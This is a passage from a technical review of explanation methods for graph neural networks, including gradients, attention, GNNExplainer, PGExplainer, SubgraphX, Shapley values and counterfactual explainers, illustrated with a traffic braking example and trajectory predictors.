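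The change had little effect on accuracy. On five benchmarks of molecules, sentences and an artificial graph, the polynomial network's accuracy ranged from 0.86 percentage points below that of an ordinary GIN to 0.72 points above it. The polynomial network sometimes needed much longer training, such as 800 passes through the data instead of 100 on a set of molecules labelled for mutagenicity. Feng and colleagues also report that the nodes their method ranked highest affected predictions more than those ranked highest by ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 points. On such a smooth network, 50 points should leave little numerical error, so exactness alone probably does not explain that advantage.

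The design is not yet ready for driving. It scores node features rather than edges, and its guarantee does not cover networks that use ReLU or the softmax step that makes attention weights add up to 1, which excludes XHGP and the usual transformer predictors. The number of points also doubles with every block, reaching 512 for ten blocks. Even when the integral is exact, the result is meaningless if the baseline is meaningless.

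### Do gradient scores find the edges that models use?

Gradients also help explain the results of GNNExplainer, a popular method that looks quite different. It learns an edge mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, so that the masked graph still gives the original prediction. He and Mishne point out that it learns this mask by following gradients. An edge's weight rises towards 1 if increasing it always supports the prediction, and falls towards 0 if increasing it always counts against the prediction.

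They checked this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer GNN predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. A trivial rule gave 1 to every edge with a gradient above 0.001 and 0 to all others. Its output had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the learned masks, where 1 means that the two are proportional. On the infection task, which used a four-layer GNN, a similar rule still reached 0.85.

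In a learned mask, edges that count against the prediction and irrelevant edges both end up near 0, so in a mask for "brake" a green light could look as unimportant as a parked car. He and Mishne recovered the opposing evidence by running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class. The difference between the two masks had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

The theory mostly covers linear networks that choose between two classes, and it assumes that an edge's gradient does not change sign as the edge's mask value falls from 1 to 0. Only a small percentage of edges broke this assumption in predictions about single nodes, but almost all did in predictions about whole graphs. The masks for whole graphs still often resembled the simple rule.

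Comparisons of plain gradients with other explanation methods give mixed results. He and Mishne cite one comparison in which gradients often beat more sophisticated methods, and another in which existing methods struggled to beat randomly chosen edges on some datasets. Some of this disagreement may come from the models. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, applied the same gradient score to eight graph models on eight datasets, mainly of citations, web pages and online shopping. They selected the highest-scoring 10% of edges within two steps of a node. They measured how far the model's confidence fell without those edges and how well its prediction held when they masked the others. They combined the two results into one score, then repeated the test with randomly chosen edges.

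On a 100-point scale, edges chosen by gradients beat randomly chosen edges by an average of 31.3 points for GFT, 27.2 for GraphSAGE and 24.3 for GIT. For the other five models, the average lead was 14 points or less. Individual results varied even more, from 51.8 points for GraphSAGE on a graph of Wikipedia articles to 3.4 for a GAT on a citation graph and 1.2 for GraphMAE on a graph of crowd workers. The lead can be small even when the gradients picked the right edges. If a model relies mainly on a node's own features, or has several sufficient reasons for its prediction, the prediction will change little whichever edges are removed. Still, an engineer cannot assume that a gradient score that worked for one predictor will work for the next.

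### The dispute over attention

The model multiplies the attention weight α_ij by the message from neighbour j and uses the product to update node i. Scoring the edge from j to i by the weight alone needs no further calculation, but it leaves out the message.

Suppose the braking model used attention, with a weight of 0.6 for the parked car k and 0.2 each for the pedestrian and the stopped vehicle. Since k's message is 0, the weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the car does not brake. Although k's message adds nothing to the sum, k affects the decision by taking weight away from the pedestrian and the stopped vehicle. Cutting k's edge raises their weights to 0.5 each, so the sum becomes 1 and the car brakes. The attention weight of 0.6 alone does not show that k prevented the braking.

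Additional layers make the weights harder to interpret, because by the second layer the message from the stopped vehicle may already contain information about the pedestrian. A problem specific to the original GAT is that it ranks neighbours in the same order whichever node receives the messages, as Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*. The model would therefore rank a pedestrian equally high for the car driving towards her and the car driving away.

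Much of the case against attention comes from outside graph learning. Neumeier and colleagues cite two such studies. Serrano and colleagues found in work on sequence data that attention weights do not necessarily indicate importance, and Hassid and colleagues found that trained language models still performed competitively when their attention weights were replaced with constants. If constant weights work nearly as well, the way weights vary between inputs cannot reveal much about individual predictions. For graphs, Knyazev and colleagues found that attention used to select nodes typically had a negligible effect on performance.

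Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023), in *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, cite later work that defends a more modest claim, that attention can serve as an explanation if someone first checks that the weights track the performance of the model in question. In a favourable example from driving, Renz and colleagues built a route planner whose attention picked out the most relevant object in a scene even when it was not the closest. On this view, attention is a proxy that helps researchers quickly choose which inputs to remove, and the effect of removing them is the evidence of whether they mattered.

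### Attention in driving models

Panagiotaki and colleagues carried out such a check on SEM-GAT, a model that estimates how a car has moved between two laser (LiDAR) scans. Its nodes are points in the scans, labelled by class (pole, pavement, car and so on), and its attention weights indicate how reliable each possible match is between a point in one scan and a point in the next. On 11 recorded drives, they ranked the classes by average attention. Poles or pavements came first on every urban and country drive, and fences came first on the motorway. They then masked the top three classes one at a time, as well as larger groups of classes, and measured the change in the model's error.

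When single classes were masked, larger disturbances to the distribution of attention came with larger changes in error, and the two rankings agreed on all drives but one. Panagiotaki and colleagues conclude that this proves attention weights are valid indicators of importance, which is too strong. SEM-GAT uses the weights directly to align the two scans, so deleting large ones would almost certainly change the result. The only classes they masked individually had high attention, so there is no low-attention class for comparison, and they found no consistent order among the top three. Their measure also treats gains and losses in accuracy alike, and adds an error in degrees to an error in metres. The test supports attention as a rough guide in a model where the weights are used directly to compute the output.

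Neumeier and colleagues, some of whom work at Audi, tested attention on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Their graph had a central node and two neighbours, each holding one number. The task was to find the most relevant of the three nodes and output the difference between its number and the central node's. In an easy version, the node with the largest number was always the most relevant. In a harder version, which node was most relevant depended on the central node's number, much as the most important car in traffic depends on who is driving where.

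They used GATv2, a revised GAT designed so that the ranking can depend on the receiving node. It computes the score from which each weight derives as

e_ij = aᵀ · LeakyReLU(Θ_R·h_i + Θ_L·h_j)

where a, Θ_R and Θ_L are learned weights and LeakyReLU is a function with one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones. In the easy version, GATv2 always gave its largest weight to the right node, though often not a very large one. In the harder version it did so in only 49.7% of cases. Neumeier and colleagues traced the failure to training. When the inputs to LeakyReLU have the same sign for all neighbours, the gradient for Θ_R is zero, and training cannot adjust the part of the model that takes the receiving node into account. A smoother function and a separate transformation for the central node raised the figure to 98.2%.

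These percentages measure how well attention matches the right answer to the task, which may differ from what the model computed. In the harder version, GATv2 also predicted badly, so its weights may have accurately reflected a model that had learned the wrong thing, which an engineer looking for faults would want to see. But the experiment does show that the road user with the highest weight is not necessarily the one that matters in the traffic situation. Even in the easy version, where the model chose correctly every time, the size of the weight was a poor measure of relevance.

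Malawade and colleagues had offered attention as an explanation in 2021 with much less evidence. Their tool builds graphs from road scenes, and their model classifies lane changes as safe or risky. After two rounds of message passing, a pooling layer scores the nodes and keeps the higher-scoring half, and the tool colours each node by its score. They show one simulated sequence, in which the scores shift towards a vehicle as it approaches and the frame with the collision stands out. This is plausible, since anyone watching would name the same vehicle, but they did not remove the vehicle to see whether the risk rating changed. A low score also does not show that a node was irrelevant, because the node has already passed messages to its neighbours before the pooling layer drops it.

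Kochakarn, De Martini and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Action Prediction through Self-Supervision on Scene Graphs*, took this approach to real recordings from Oxford. Their model predicts the driver's next action from five frames. They chose attention over Grad-CAM partly because it needs no extra processing and also scores the frames. They judged the attention maps by eye. In one scene, a parked truck with its hazard lights on received less attention than the oncoming traffic. In another, a traffic light turned green and the model predicted the driver's action wrongly. Most of its attention was on the first frame, when the light was still amber. Kochakarn and colleagues suggest this may explain the mistake. They could have tested this by deleting that frame, or changing its light to green, and running the model again.

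## Which part of the graph carries the prediction?

A saliency method rates each edge separately, but an engineer would often rather know which combination of road users and lanes was enough to produce the output. Such a combination is an explanatory subgraph, the part of the input graph that a method presents as the reason for a prediction. Finding one is hard because the number of candidates doubles with each added edge. A graph with 30 edges has more than a billion subgraphs, and the scene around a car can have hundreds of edges.

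### Learning a mask for one prediction

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, turned the search into a problem that gradients can solve. They defined the best explanation of a prediction Y as the small subgraph G_S with the highest mutual information

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

where the entropy H measures uncertainty. The first term does not depend on the subgraph, since the trained model stays fixed. Maximising the mutual information therefore means finding the subgraph that leaves the model most certain of its prediction when that subgraph is its only input.

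Instead of testing subgraphs one at a time, GNNExplainer gives every edge a random starting number M_ij, converts it to a mask weight a_ij = σ(M_ij), where the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the edge's message by that weight. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to reduce a loss whose main terms are

L = −ln P(y | masked graph) + λ₁·Σ a_ij + λ₂·Σ [−a_ij·ln a_ij − (1 − a_ij)·ln(1 − a_ij)]

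The first term is small when the model still gives its original prediction y with high probability. The size penalty λ₁·Σ a_ij grows with the total edge weight in the mask. The last term, the entropy penalty, is zero for weights of 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes the mask to either keep or drop each edge.

GNNExplainer uses a separate mask for node features such as speed. It replaces masked features with random values drawn from the data. Setting them to zero would be misleading because zero can be an important value. For example, a car with a speed of zero makes the cars behind it stop. All nodes share one feature mask, so the mask can show that speed mattered but not which node's speed did.

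At the end, most weights are close to but not exactly 0 or 1, so a threshold is needed to turn them into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues used the highest threshold that left a subgraph of a chosen minimum size, then kept only the connected piece containing the node whose prediction they were explaining. They set the minimum to 10 on real datasets and, on artificial graphs with a known correct answer, to the size of that answer, which nobody knows in practice. Because they chose the minimum size themselves, an explanation with ten elements doesn't show that the model used ten.

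The method takes 100 to 300 optimisation steps per prediction, and each step runs the model and computes a gradient. At 10 milliseconds a step, 300 steps would take 3 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. A thousand such scenes would take 50 minutes, which is fine for an overnight run.

GNNExplainer's main assumption is that a model behaves sensibly when edges are only partly present. In the derivation, Ying and colleagues replace an average over many random subgraphs with a single averaged subgraph. This step is valid only if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). They acknowledge that this is not true of neural networks, but report that the method often finds good explanations anyway. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues use the term "introduced evidence" for the resulting risk that an edge weight such as 0.4 can add new meaning or noise to the graph. The entropy penalty reduces this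 problem but does not remove it.

### Two reasons to brake, one mask

In the braking example, the score s equals 1 whenever a_p + a_v is at least 1. If s is taken as the probability of braking, the first term of the loss is −ln s, and many masks reduce it to zero:

| Mask (a_p, a_v, a_k) | Score s | Sum of weights | Entropy term, before λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
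| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The size penalty removes the parked car and favours masks with a_p + a_v = 1. It does not push the sum lower because, with the weight of 0.005 that Ying and colleagues used, going from 1 to 0.9 would reduce the size penalty by only 0.0005 but increase the first term by 0.105. Among these masks, the entropy penalty favours those that keep only the pedestrian or only the stopped vehicle.

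The gates' starting values determine whether the explanation keeps the pedestrian or the vehicle. If the pedestrian's gate starts slightly further open than the vehicle's, gradient descent opens it fully and closes the other. If the vehicle's gate starts further open, the reverse happens. Because the starting values are random, two runs on the same scene can produce different explanations. If both gates start almost fully open, the entropy penalty can also hold both at 1, although that mask is larger than necessary.

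Each single-reason mask is correct by GNNExplainer's criterion, because either road user alone is enough to make the car brake. But a mask that shows only the stopped vehicle doesn't mean that the pedestrian had no effect. An engineer can check for another sufficient reason by deleting the road user in the explanation and running the model again. If the car still brakes, there was another reason, and a new mask should find it.

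Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) report in *ZORRO* that trained GNNs, like the invented example, can have several explanations with no elements in common, because the same information reaches the prediction from different parts of the graph. Their method avoids half-present inputs by adding one whole node or feature at a time, choosing whichever best preserves the prediction while random values fill everything not yet chosen. Random values make the test stricter than zeros would. In their small example, a model outputs 1 if the values of four nodes add up to at least 0. A subgraph of two nodes passes if the other two are set to 0, but fails if one of those is −2. In traffic, "the car ahead is moving" might explain why the focal agent keeps going when everything else is blank, yet fail once a random pedestrian appears. ZORRO never removes an element once it has been chosen, so an early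 pick can lead to a larger explanation than necessary.

### One network for every scene

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, proposed PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce the masks for all predictions. To explain the output at node v, this network gives the edge between i and j the score

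ω_ij = MLP([z_i ; z_j ; z_v])

where z_i, z_j and z_v are the numbers that the GNN holds for the three nodes after its last layer, joined into one list. During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random mask weight:

a_ij = σ((ω_ij + ln ε − ln(1 − ε)) / τ)

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. For a score of 2 and ε = 0.3, the weight is 0.76 at τ = 1 but above 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore makes the mask nearly binary while keeping the formula smooth enough for gradients. At a low temperature, an edge with a score of 2 is kept in about 88% of draws.

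PGExplainer's loss compares the model's output on the masked graph with its output on the full graph, and *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a further penalty that keeps the mask sparse. The comparison differs slightly from GNNExplainer's. Suppose a model gives braking a probability of 0.6. The first term of GNNExplainer's loss keeps falling as the masked probability rises from 0.6 to 1, so it rewards masks that discard evidence against braking. PGExplainer's comparison term is lowest at 0.6, where the two outputs match, which makes it more useful for explaining a model that was unsure whether to brake.

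PGExplainer returns a score for every edge, and the user keeps the highest-scoring edges. After training, explaining a new scene takes one run of the GNN and one of the mask network, which suits an engineer with thousands of scenes. But the method needs the GNN's internal numbers, so a crash investigator could not use it if the manufacturer let her see only the model's inputs and outputs. It also assumes that a mask network trained on ordinary scenes works on unusual ones. If the training scenes contain few people pushing bicycles, a strange explanation for such a scene may arise because the mask network had few similar scenes to train on, rather than because the GNN is at fault.

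Luo and colleagues also assume that the mask keeps or drops each edge independently, as does GNNExplainer's derivation. In the braking example, this assumption prevents the mask from representing "one of p and v is enough", which would require it to keep exactly one of them each time. If the mask keeps each with probability 0.5, it drops both a quarter of the time, and then the car does not brake. To avoid that loss, training has to raise at least one of the probabilities close to 1.

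GraphMask, from *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), also trains a network over the whole dataset, but it decides separately for each layer which messages the model doesn't need. For example, information about a distant pedestrian may reach the focal agent through another vehicle, along one edge in the first layer and another in the second. GraphMask can keep those two messages and drop the ones that the same edges carry in the other layer, whereas a single mask for the input graph has to keep or drop each edge in both layers.

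GraphMask replaces each dropped message with a learned vector, so a node keeps the same number of neighbours. In a GCN, deleting a message would change the weights of the others, and the replacement avoids this. However, the vector is part of the explanation method and is trained to preserve the model's predictions. GraphMask therefore shows that a fixed vector can replace the message, which is not quite the same as showing that the model would give the same output without the road user.

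### Searching for a connected subgraph

The highest-scoring edges may be in different parts of a scene, with nothing connecting them. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* that people understand connected subgraphs better, and their method, SubgraphX, considers only those.

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. The search starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time until the remaining subgraph is small enough. At each step it picks the removal with the highest value of

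Q + λ·R·√(ΣC) / (1 + C)

where R is the score of the subgraph that the removal would leave, Q is the average final score of earlier attempts that made this removal, C counts those attempts and ΣC counts all attempts from the same point. A removal that the search has rarely tried has a small C and so gets a bonus, which keeps the search from settling too early. After a set number of attempts, SubgraphX returns the best of the small subgraphs it reached.

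The score of a subgraph is its Shapley value, the average contribution of an element over all orders in which the elements could be added. For an element i among n elements in total, it is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

The sum runs over every set S of other elements, |S| is the number of elements in S, and f is the model's output when only the listed elements are present. In the braking example the pedestrian's value has four terms:

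| Already present | Weight | Score without p | Score with p | Contribution × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| k | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| v | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v and k | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 0.5. By symmetry the stopped vehicle also gets 0.5, and the parked car gets 0 because it never changes the score. Integrated Gradients gave the same values with an empty baseline. Both reasons remain visible, whereas a GNNExplainer mask drops one of them. But the values alone don't show that each reason was sufficient, because a model that brakes only when both the pedestrian and the vehicle are present would also produce 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

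SubgraphX partly avoids this problem by treating a whole subgraph as one element. If the focal car is always present, the pair of p and v has a Shapley value of 1, compared with 0.5 for either alone. SubgraphX would therefore return both if the size limit allows it, and an arbitrary one if the limit allows only one. The user again chooses this limit.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of sets S doubles with every element. Twenty road users and lane segments have about a million subsets, and 100 have about 10³⁰. SubgraphX reduces the work by counting only nodes within reach of the subgraph's messages and by sampling some of the sets. It is still slow because the search scores every possible removal at every step. Reducing a scene from 30 removable nodes to 5 means scoring up to 450 subgraphs on the first attempt. With 100 samples per score and two model runs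 per sample, that attempt takes up to 90,000 runs. The search makes many attempts for each prediction, though it can reuse scores it has already calculated.

*QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) describes two newer methods that aim to shorten this computation. GNNShap runs many samples in parallel on a graphics processor, but it still only estimates the values. GraphSHAP-IQ calculates them exactly, using the fact that a node can affect only nodes within a few steps of it. This works well for sparse graphs and models with few layers, provided that the model combines its nodes' outputs linearly at the end. It helps little with a transformer predictor, because every element can influence every other in a single layer.

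Computing Shapley values also requires a model output for every incomplete scene. Jena and colleagues represent an absent node by setting its features to zero. Like the all-zero baseline of Integrated Gradients, this would not remove a road user from a traffic scene, so a traffic model requires deleting the node or giving it an "absent" marker that the model learned in training.

### Replacing the model with a simpler one

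A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the GNN for inputs similar to the one in question, and the explanation comes from this simpler model. *PGM-Explainer* (2020) introduced a method of the same name that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each. According to *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2022), PGM-Explainer randomly changes the features of some nodes, runs the GNN, and records which nodes it changed and what happened to the prediction. After many repetitions, it discards nodes with no statistical link to the outcome and fits the Bayesian network to the rest.

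In the braking example, suppose PGM-Explainer changes a node by setting its message to 0, and each node has an even chance of being changed in each trial. The decision flips in half of the trials in which the pedestrian changes and in none of the others. PGM-Explainer can therefore detect the link between the pedestrian and the decision, even though changing the pedestrian alone has no effect. Its probability table can also show that the decision flips only when p and v both change, which neither an edge mask nor Shapley values can express.

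This requires enough trials in which both p and v change. If each node changes in only 10% of trials, p and v change together in about ten trials out of a thousand, and three sufficient reasons would all change together in only about one. The method doesn't need access to the GNN's internals, so an outside investigator could use it. But it explains nodes and not edges, so it can identify a pedestrian without showing whether her information reached the focal agent directly or through another vehicle. *PGM-Explainer* also reports signs that users preferred its explanations, but this is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

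Simpler surrogates lose more information about the model. According to Kakkad and colleagues, GraphSVX fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs and presents the coefficients as the explanation. An unweighted regression on the four combinations of p and v illustrates the loss. The best fit, 0.25 + 0.5·a_p + 0.5·a_v, gives 0.25 with neither road user, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, while the true scores are 0, 1 and 1. The coefficients look reasonable, but a linear function of a_p and a_v cannot show that a second road user adds nothing to the score when one is already present. Anyone using a surrogate should therefore check how closely it fits before interpreting its coefficients.

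GraphLIME selects important node features by comparing the target node with its neighbours and their predictions. It would not suit a trajectory predictor that outputs only the focal agent's path, because the neighbours would have no predictions to compare. RelEx trains a second GNN as a surrogate and looks for a mask on the surrogate. Yuan and colleagues object in their survey that the surrogate is also a black box, and that the same mask could be learned on the original model.

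### Edge types, moving scenes and predicted paths

The original methods mostly classified nodes or whole graphs with one type of edge. A trajectory predictor such as XHGP handles several types of edge and a scene that changes over time, and its output is in metres.

Edge types are the easiest to accommodate. Ying and colleagues note that GNNExplainer can learn a separate mask for each type, and Carrasco Limeros and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to XHGP. However, the final threshold can exclude the rarer types. XHGP connects the focal agent to every lane segment in the area, so a scene might have 60 lane edges and two that involve a pedestrian. If many lane edges have moderately high weights, the ten highest-weighted edges could all be lane edges. An engineer can set a threshold for each type, or make the size penalty depend on the average weight within a type rather than the total. Either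 choice affects which types appear in the explanation, so she should make it before looking at the results. With PGExplainer, the mask network also needs the edge type as an input, since two nodes can have more than one relation. The first applications of GraphMask examined which edge types two language-processing models relied on, one that labels who did what in a sentence and one that answers questions.

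Kakkad and colleagues treat explainers for graphs that change over time as a category of their own. The direct extension of an edge mask is a weight a_ij(t) for each edge at each moment t. Twenty snapshots of a scene with 200 edges then need 4,000 weights, and many different masks will preserve the output about equally well. A penalty on the change from one moment to the next,

λ₃·Σ |a_ij(t) − a_ij(t − 1)|

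favours explanations in which an edge matters for a continuous period. This is easier to read, but it can smear out a brief event such as a single flash of an indicator.

XHGP condenses each road user's two-second history into the node's starting values instead of using separate snapshots. Masking its edges can show that a pedestrian mattered, but not whether the model relied on her latest step or on her standing still a second earlier. An engineer has to mask parts of the history to find that out. In a model that rebuilds its graph after each piece of the path, as Xu and colleagues' does, cutting an early edge moves the predicted car, which changes the edges that exist later. The engineer can either let the later graphs change, which gives the full effect of the cut, or hold them fixed, which isolates the effect of the one message removed.

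For path outputs, a distance between trajectories replaces the classification loss:

D = (1/T)·Σ_t ‖ŷ_t(full graph) − ŷ_t(masked graph)‖

where ŷ_t is the predicted position at time step t and T is the number of steps. The comparison is with the model's own forecast on the full graph. Using the path that the road user really took would reward masks that make the forecast more accurate, and would no longer explain the forecast that the model gave.

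Suppose the model forecasts from the full graph that a car will be 8, 12 and 13 m down the lane after one, two and three seconds, and from a masked graph that it will be at 8, 13 and 17 m. The differences are 0, 1 and 4 m, so their average, D, is about 1.7 m. D doesn't show that the missing part of the graph mattered mostly in the third second. D is also in metres, so a size penalty tuned for probabilities will have the wrong strength. It needs to be reset, for instance so that the masked graph's forecast stays within 0.2 m of the original.

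Most predictors output several paths with a probability for each. If a model gives "straight on" 51% and "turn left" 49%, a tiny change can swap their ranking, and the difference between the most likely paths before and after the change then jumps by many metres. Comparing each path with its counterpart avoids the jump but misses a pedestrian who only shifts the probabilities. A usable loss needs one term for the shapes of the paths and another for their probabilities. It must also match the paths correctly when the model does not list them in a fixed order.

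Shapley values need a single number as the output, and D is a poor choice because it has no sign. If the engineer instead uses the distance the car covers in three seconds, a pedestrian might get −10 m and a green light +6 m. The values add up to the difference between the forecasts for the full scene and the empty one.

### The early methods in recent comparisons

Recent comparisons mostly use molecules, proteins and small artificial graphs rather than traffic, and they are unkind to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Jena and colleagues tested explainers on graphs of eight nodes in which they knew the decisive pair of nodes, such as the two ends of a bridge between two rings. They measured how often an explainer put these nodes among its top two:

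| Method | Bridge graphs | House-or-ring graphs |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0% | 0% |
| GNNExplainer | 10% | 50% |
| SubgraphX | 100% | 79% |
| Exact Shapley values | 100% | 100% |

The GNNs had only 50 or 60 training graphs, and PGExplainer's zeros may mean that its mask network failed to train properly. The test supports the Shapley approach on small graphs, but it gives less support to the quantum algorithm that Jena and colleagues propose for calculating the values. Their procedure first runs the GNN on every subset of nodes, which is the step that becomes impossible on large graphs, and their simulations of the quantum part took 31 and 42 hours. An eight-node graph has only 256 subsets, so an ordinary computer can calculate its exact values.

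The earlier survey by Yuan and colleagues found a similar order. On graphs built from sentences, with 30% of the graph selected, removing the selection lowered the probability of the prediction by an average of 0.095 for GNNExplainer, 0.092 for random selection and 0.315 for SubgraphX. Some of the survey's authors had also developed SubgraphX. GNNExplainer did better on an artificial task about single nodes, which is closer to forecasting one focal agent. The drop there was 0.293, against 0.188 for random selection.

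Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, compared explainers on ten datasets. Their score takes the loss of confidence after removing the explanation and subtracts the loss after keeping only the explanation, so higher is better. Averaging their published results over the ten datasets gives:

| Method | Explaining a GIN | Explaining a GCN |
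|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| Eig-Search | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| SeeExplainer | 68.9 | 66.5 |

SeeExplainer, Chen and colleagues' own method, first divides the graph into groups of closely connected nodes, then removes each group as a whole and keeps those whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. Testing whole groups makes sense because in a molecule, a nitrogen atom and its two oxygens can matter together even when no single bond does. The same may be true of a queue of cars at a junction.

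The size of SeeExplainer's lead is less convincing. The score averages results across settings where an explanation should leave out 50% to 90% of the graph. SeeExplainer's results hardly changed between these settings, and Chen and colleagues explain that its output does not depend on such parameters. It therefore seems to have returned the same subgraph each time, while the other methods had to meet the limits. If that subgraph was larger than the limits allowed, the comparison was unfair. SeeExplainer also selects groups by almost the same drop in confidence that the score measures. Chen and colleagues did not test SubgraphX, the strongest of the early methods. Still, GNNExplainer's low scores fit the earlier results, and Eig-Search, which is not Chen and colleagues' method, also scored more than four times as high as GNNExplainer.

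## What would have to change for the model to decide differently?

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that makes the model decide differently. For example, without the pedestrian and the stopped vehicle, the car would have driven on. The aim is to find the smallest such change, so the user doesn't have to set its size in advance, as is usually necessary with subgraph methods, which keep the part of a graph that preserves a prediction.

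De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, state the problem as finding the nearest graph on which the model's output differs:

G* = argmin Δ(G, G′), over all graphs G′ with Φ(G′) ≠ Φ(G)

Here G is the original graph, Φ is the trained model and Δ is a distance between graphs, such as the number of edges added or deleted. Several graphs can be equally close to G, so a prediction may have more than one smallest counterfactual.

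The definition fits a model that chooses between classes. A trajectory predictor outputs positions, and almost any change to the scene moves them by a few millimetres, so an engineer first has to define what counts as a different decision, for instance a forecast that ends in another lane or a stopping point that moves by more than 2 m. The engineer also has to decide how much each edge counts towards the distance, because if all edges count the same, losing one of 60 lane edges is as big a change as losing the only edge to a pedestrian.

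### Deleting edges with CF-GNNExplainer

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, adapted the mask of GNNExplainer to this problem. Their method explains a prediction about one node and works as follows:

1. Give every edge within reach of the node a number, initially 1. Apply the sigmoid function, then keep the edge if the result is at least 0.5 and delete it otherwise. Since σ(1) is 0.73, every edge is present at the start.
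2. Run the trained GNN on the remaining graph. If the prediction has changed, this graph is a counterfactual. Store it unless an earlier one needed fewer deletions.
3. Calculate the loss L = 1[prediction unchanged]·ln P(y | remaining graph) + β·(number of deleted edges), where y is the original prediction and the bracket equals 1 or 0.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent and repeat, up to 500 times.

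While the prediction is unchanged, the first term of the loss rewards deletions that make y less probable. Once the prediction changes, only the second term remains, and it reverses unnecessary deletions. Step 2 uses whole edges, so the method avoids the partially present edges of GNNExplainer, and every counterfactual it returns changes the model's prediction.

Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three artificial graphs in which a GNN had to recognise nodes belonging to an attached pattern, such as a ring of six nodes. The method deleted an average of 2.09, 1.47 and 2.39 edges on the three graphs, respectively. For nodes in a pattern, between 94% and 96% of the explanations deleted only edges of that pattern. However, the method found no counterfactual for 21%, 7% and 39% of the nodes. On the densest graph, deleting all of a node's own edges failed less often (21% compared with 39%),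 but took more than ten deletions.

These success rates depend heavily on the set-up. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, ran CF-GNNExplainer with their own trained models on two of the graphs Lucic and colleagues had used. It found counterfactuals for every node tested on the densest graph, up from 61% in the earlier study, but for only 39% on the graph with rings, down from 79%. The explanations were small in both studies.

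### Removing both reasons to brake

In the braking example, the car drives on only if both the pedestrian p and the stopped vehicle v are removed, so the smallest counterfactual is to remove both.

Suppose the pedestrian was a false detection, perhaps a reflection in a shop window, and an engineer wants to know whether a better detector would have prevented the braking. The counterfactual shows that it would not, because the car would still have braked for the stopped vehicle. A sufficient subgraph containing only p wrongly suggests that a better detector would have been enough.

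Counterfactuals also distinguish two models that have the same Shapley values. The table compares the braking model with a stricter one that brakes only if both road users are present.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set that makes the car brake | p, or v | p and v together |
| Smallest deletion that stops the braking | p and v together | p, or v |
| Shapley values of p, v and k | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

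CF-GNNExplainer would miss the counterfactual in the first column. Because of saturation, the gradient of the score is zero for every edge, and the only remaining term in the loss penalises deletions. The optimisation therefore never moves towards a deletion, and after 500 rounds the method returns nothing. An engineer could wrongly conclude that no change to the scene would alter the decision.

Trying every combination avoids this trap and is often practical. A scene with 20 removable road users has 20 single removals and 190 pairs, which take about two seconds to test at 10 milliseconds per model run. Searching edge by edge takes much longer. With 200 edges, testing all 19,900 pairs takes just over three minutes, and testing all 1.3 million triples takes more than three and a half hours.

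### Sufficient and necessary at once

A counterfactual can also be too small to explain much. A molecule may owe its toxicity to a group of nine bonds, and breaking two or three of them may be enough to change the prediction. Those two or three bonds don't show what the group is. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, therefore proposed CF², which looks for an explanation that preserves the prediction when it is kept and changes the prediction when it is removed. It learns a mask for edges and features by minimising

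(sum of mask weights) + λ·[α·L_f + (1 − α)·L_c]

L_f = ReLU(0.5 + P(r | explanation only) − P(y | explanation only))

L_c = ReLU(0.5 + P(y | everything else) − P(r | everything else))

where r is the most probable class other than the original prediction y. L_f is zero when the explanation alone gives y a lead of at least 0.5 over r, and L_c is zero when the rest of the graph gives r a lead of at least 0.5 over y. Tan and colleagues set α to 0.6, which puts slightly more weight on sufficiency.

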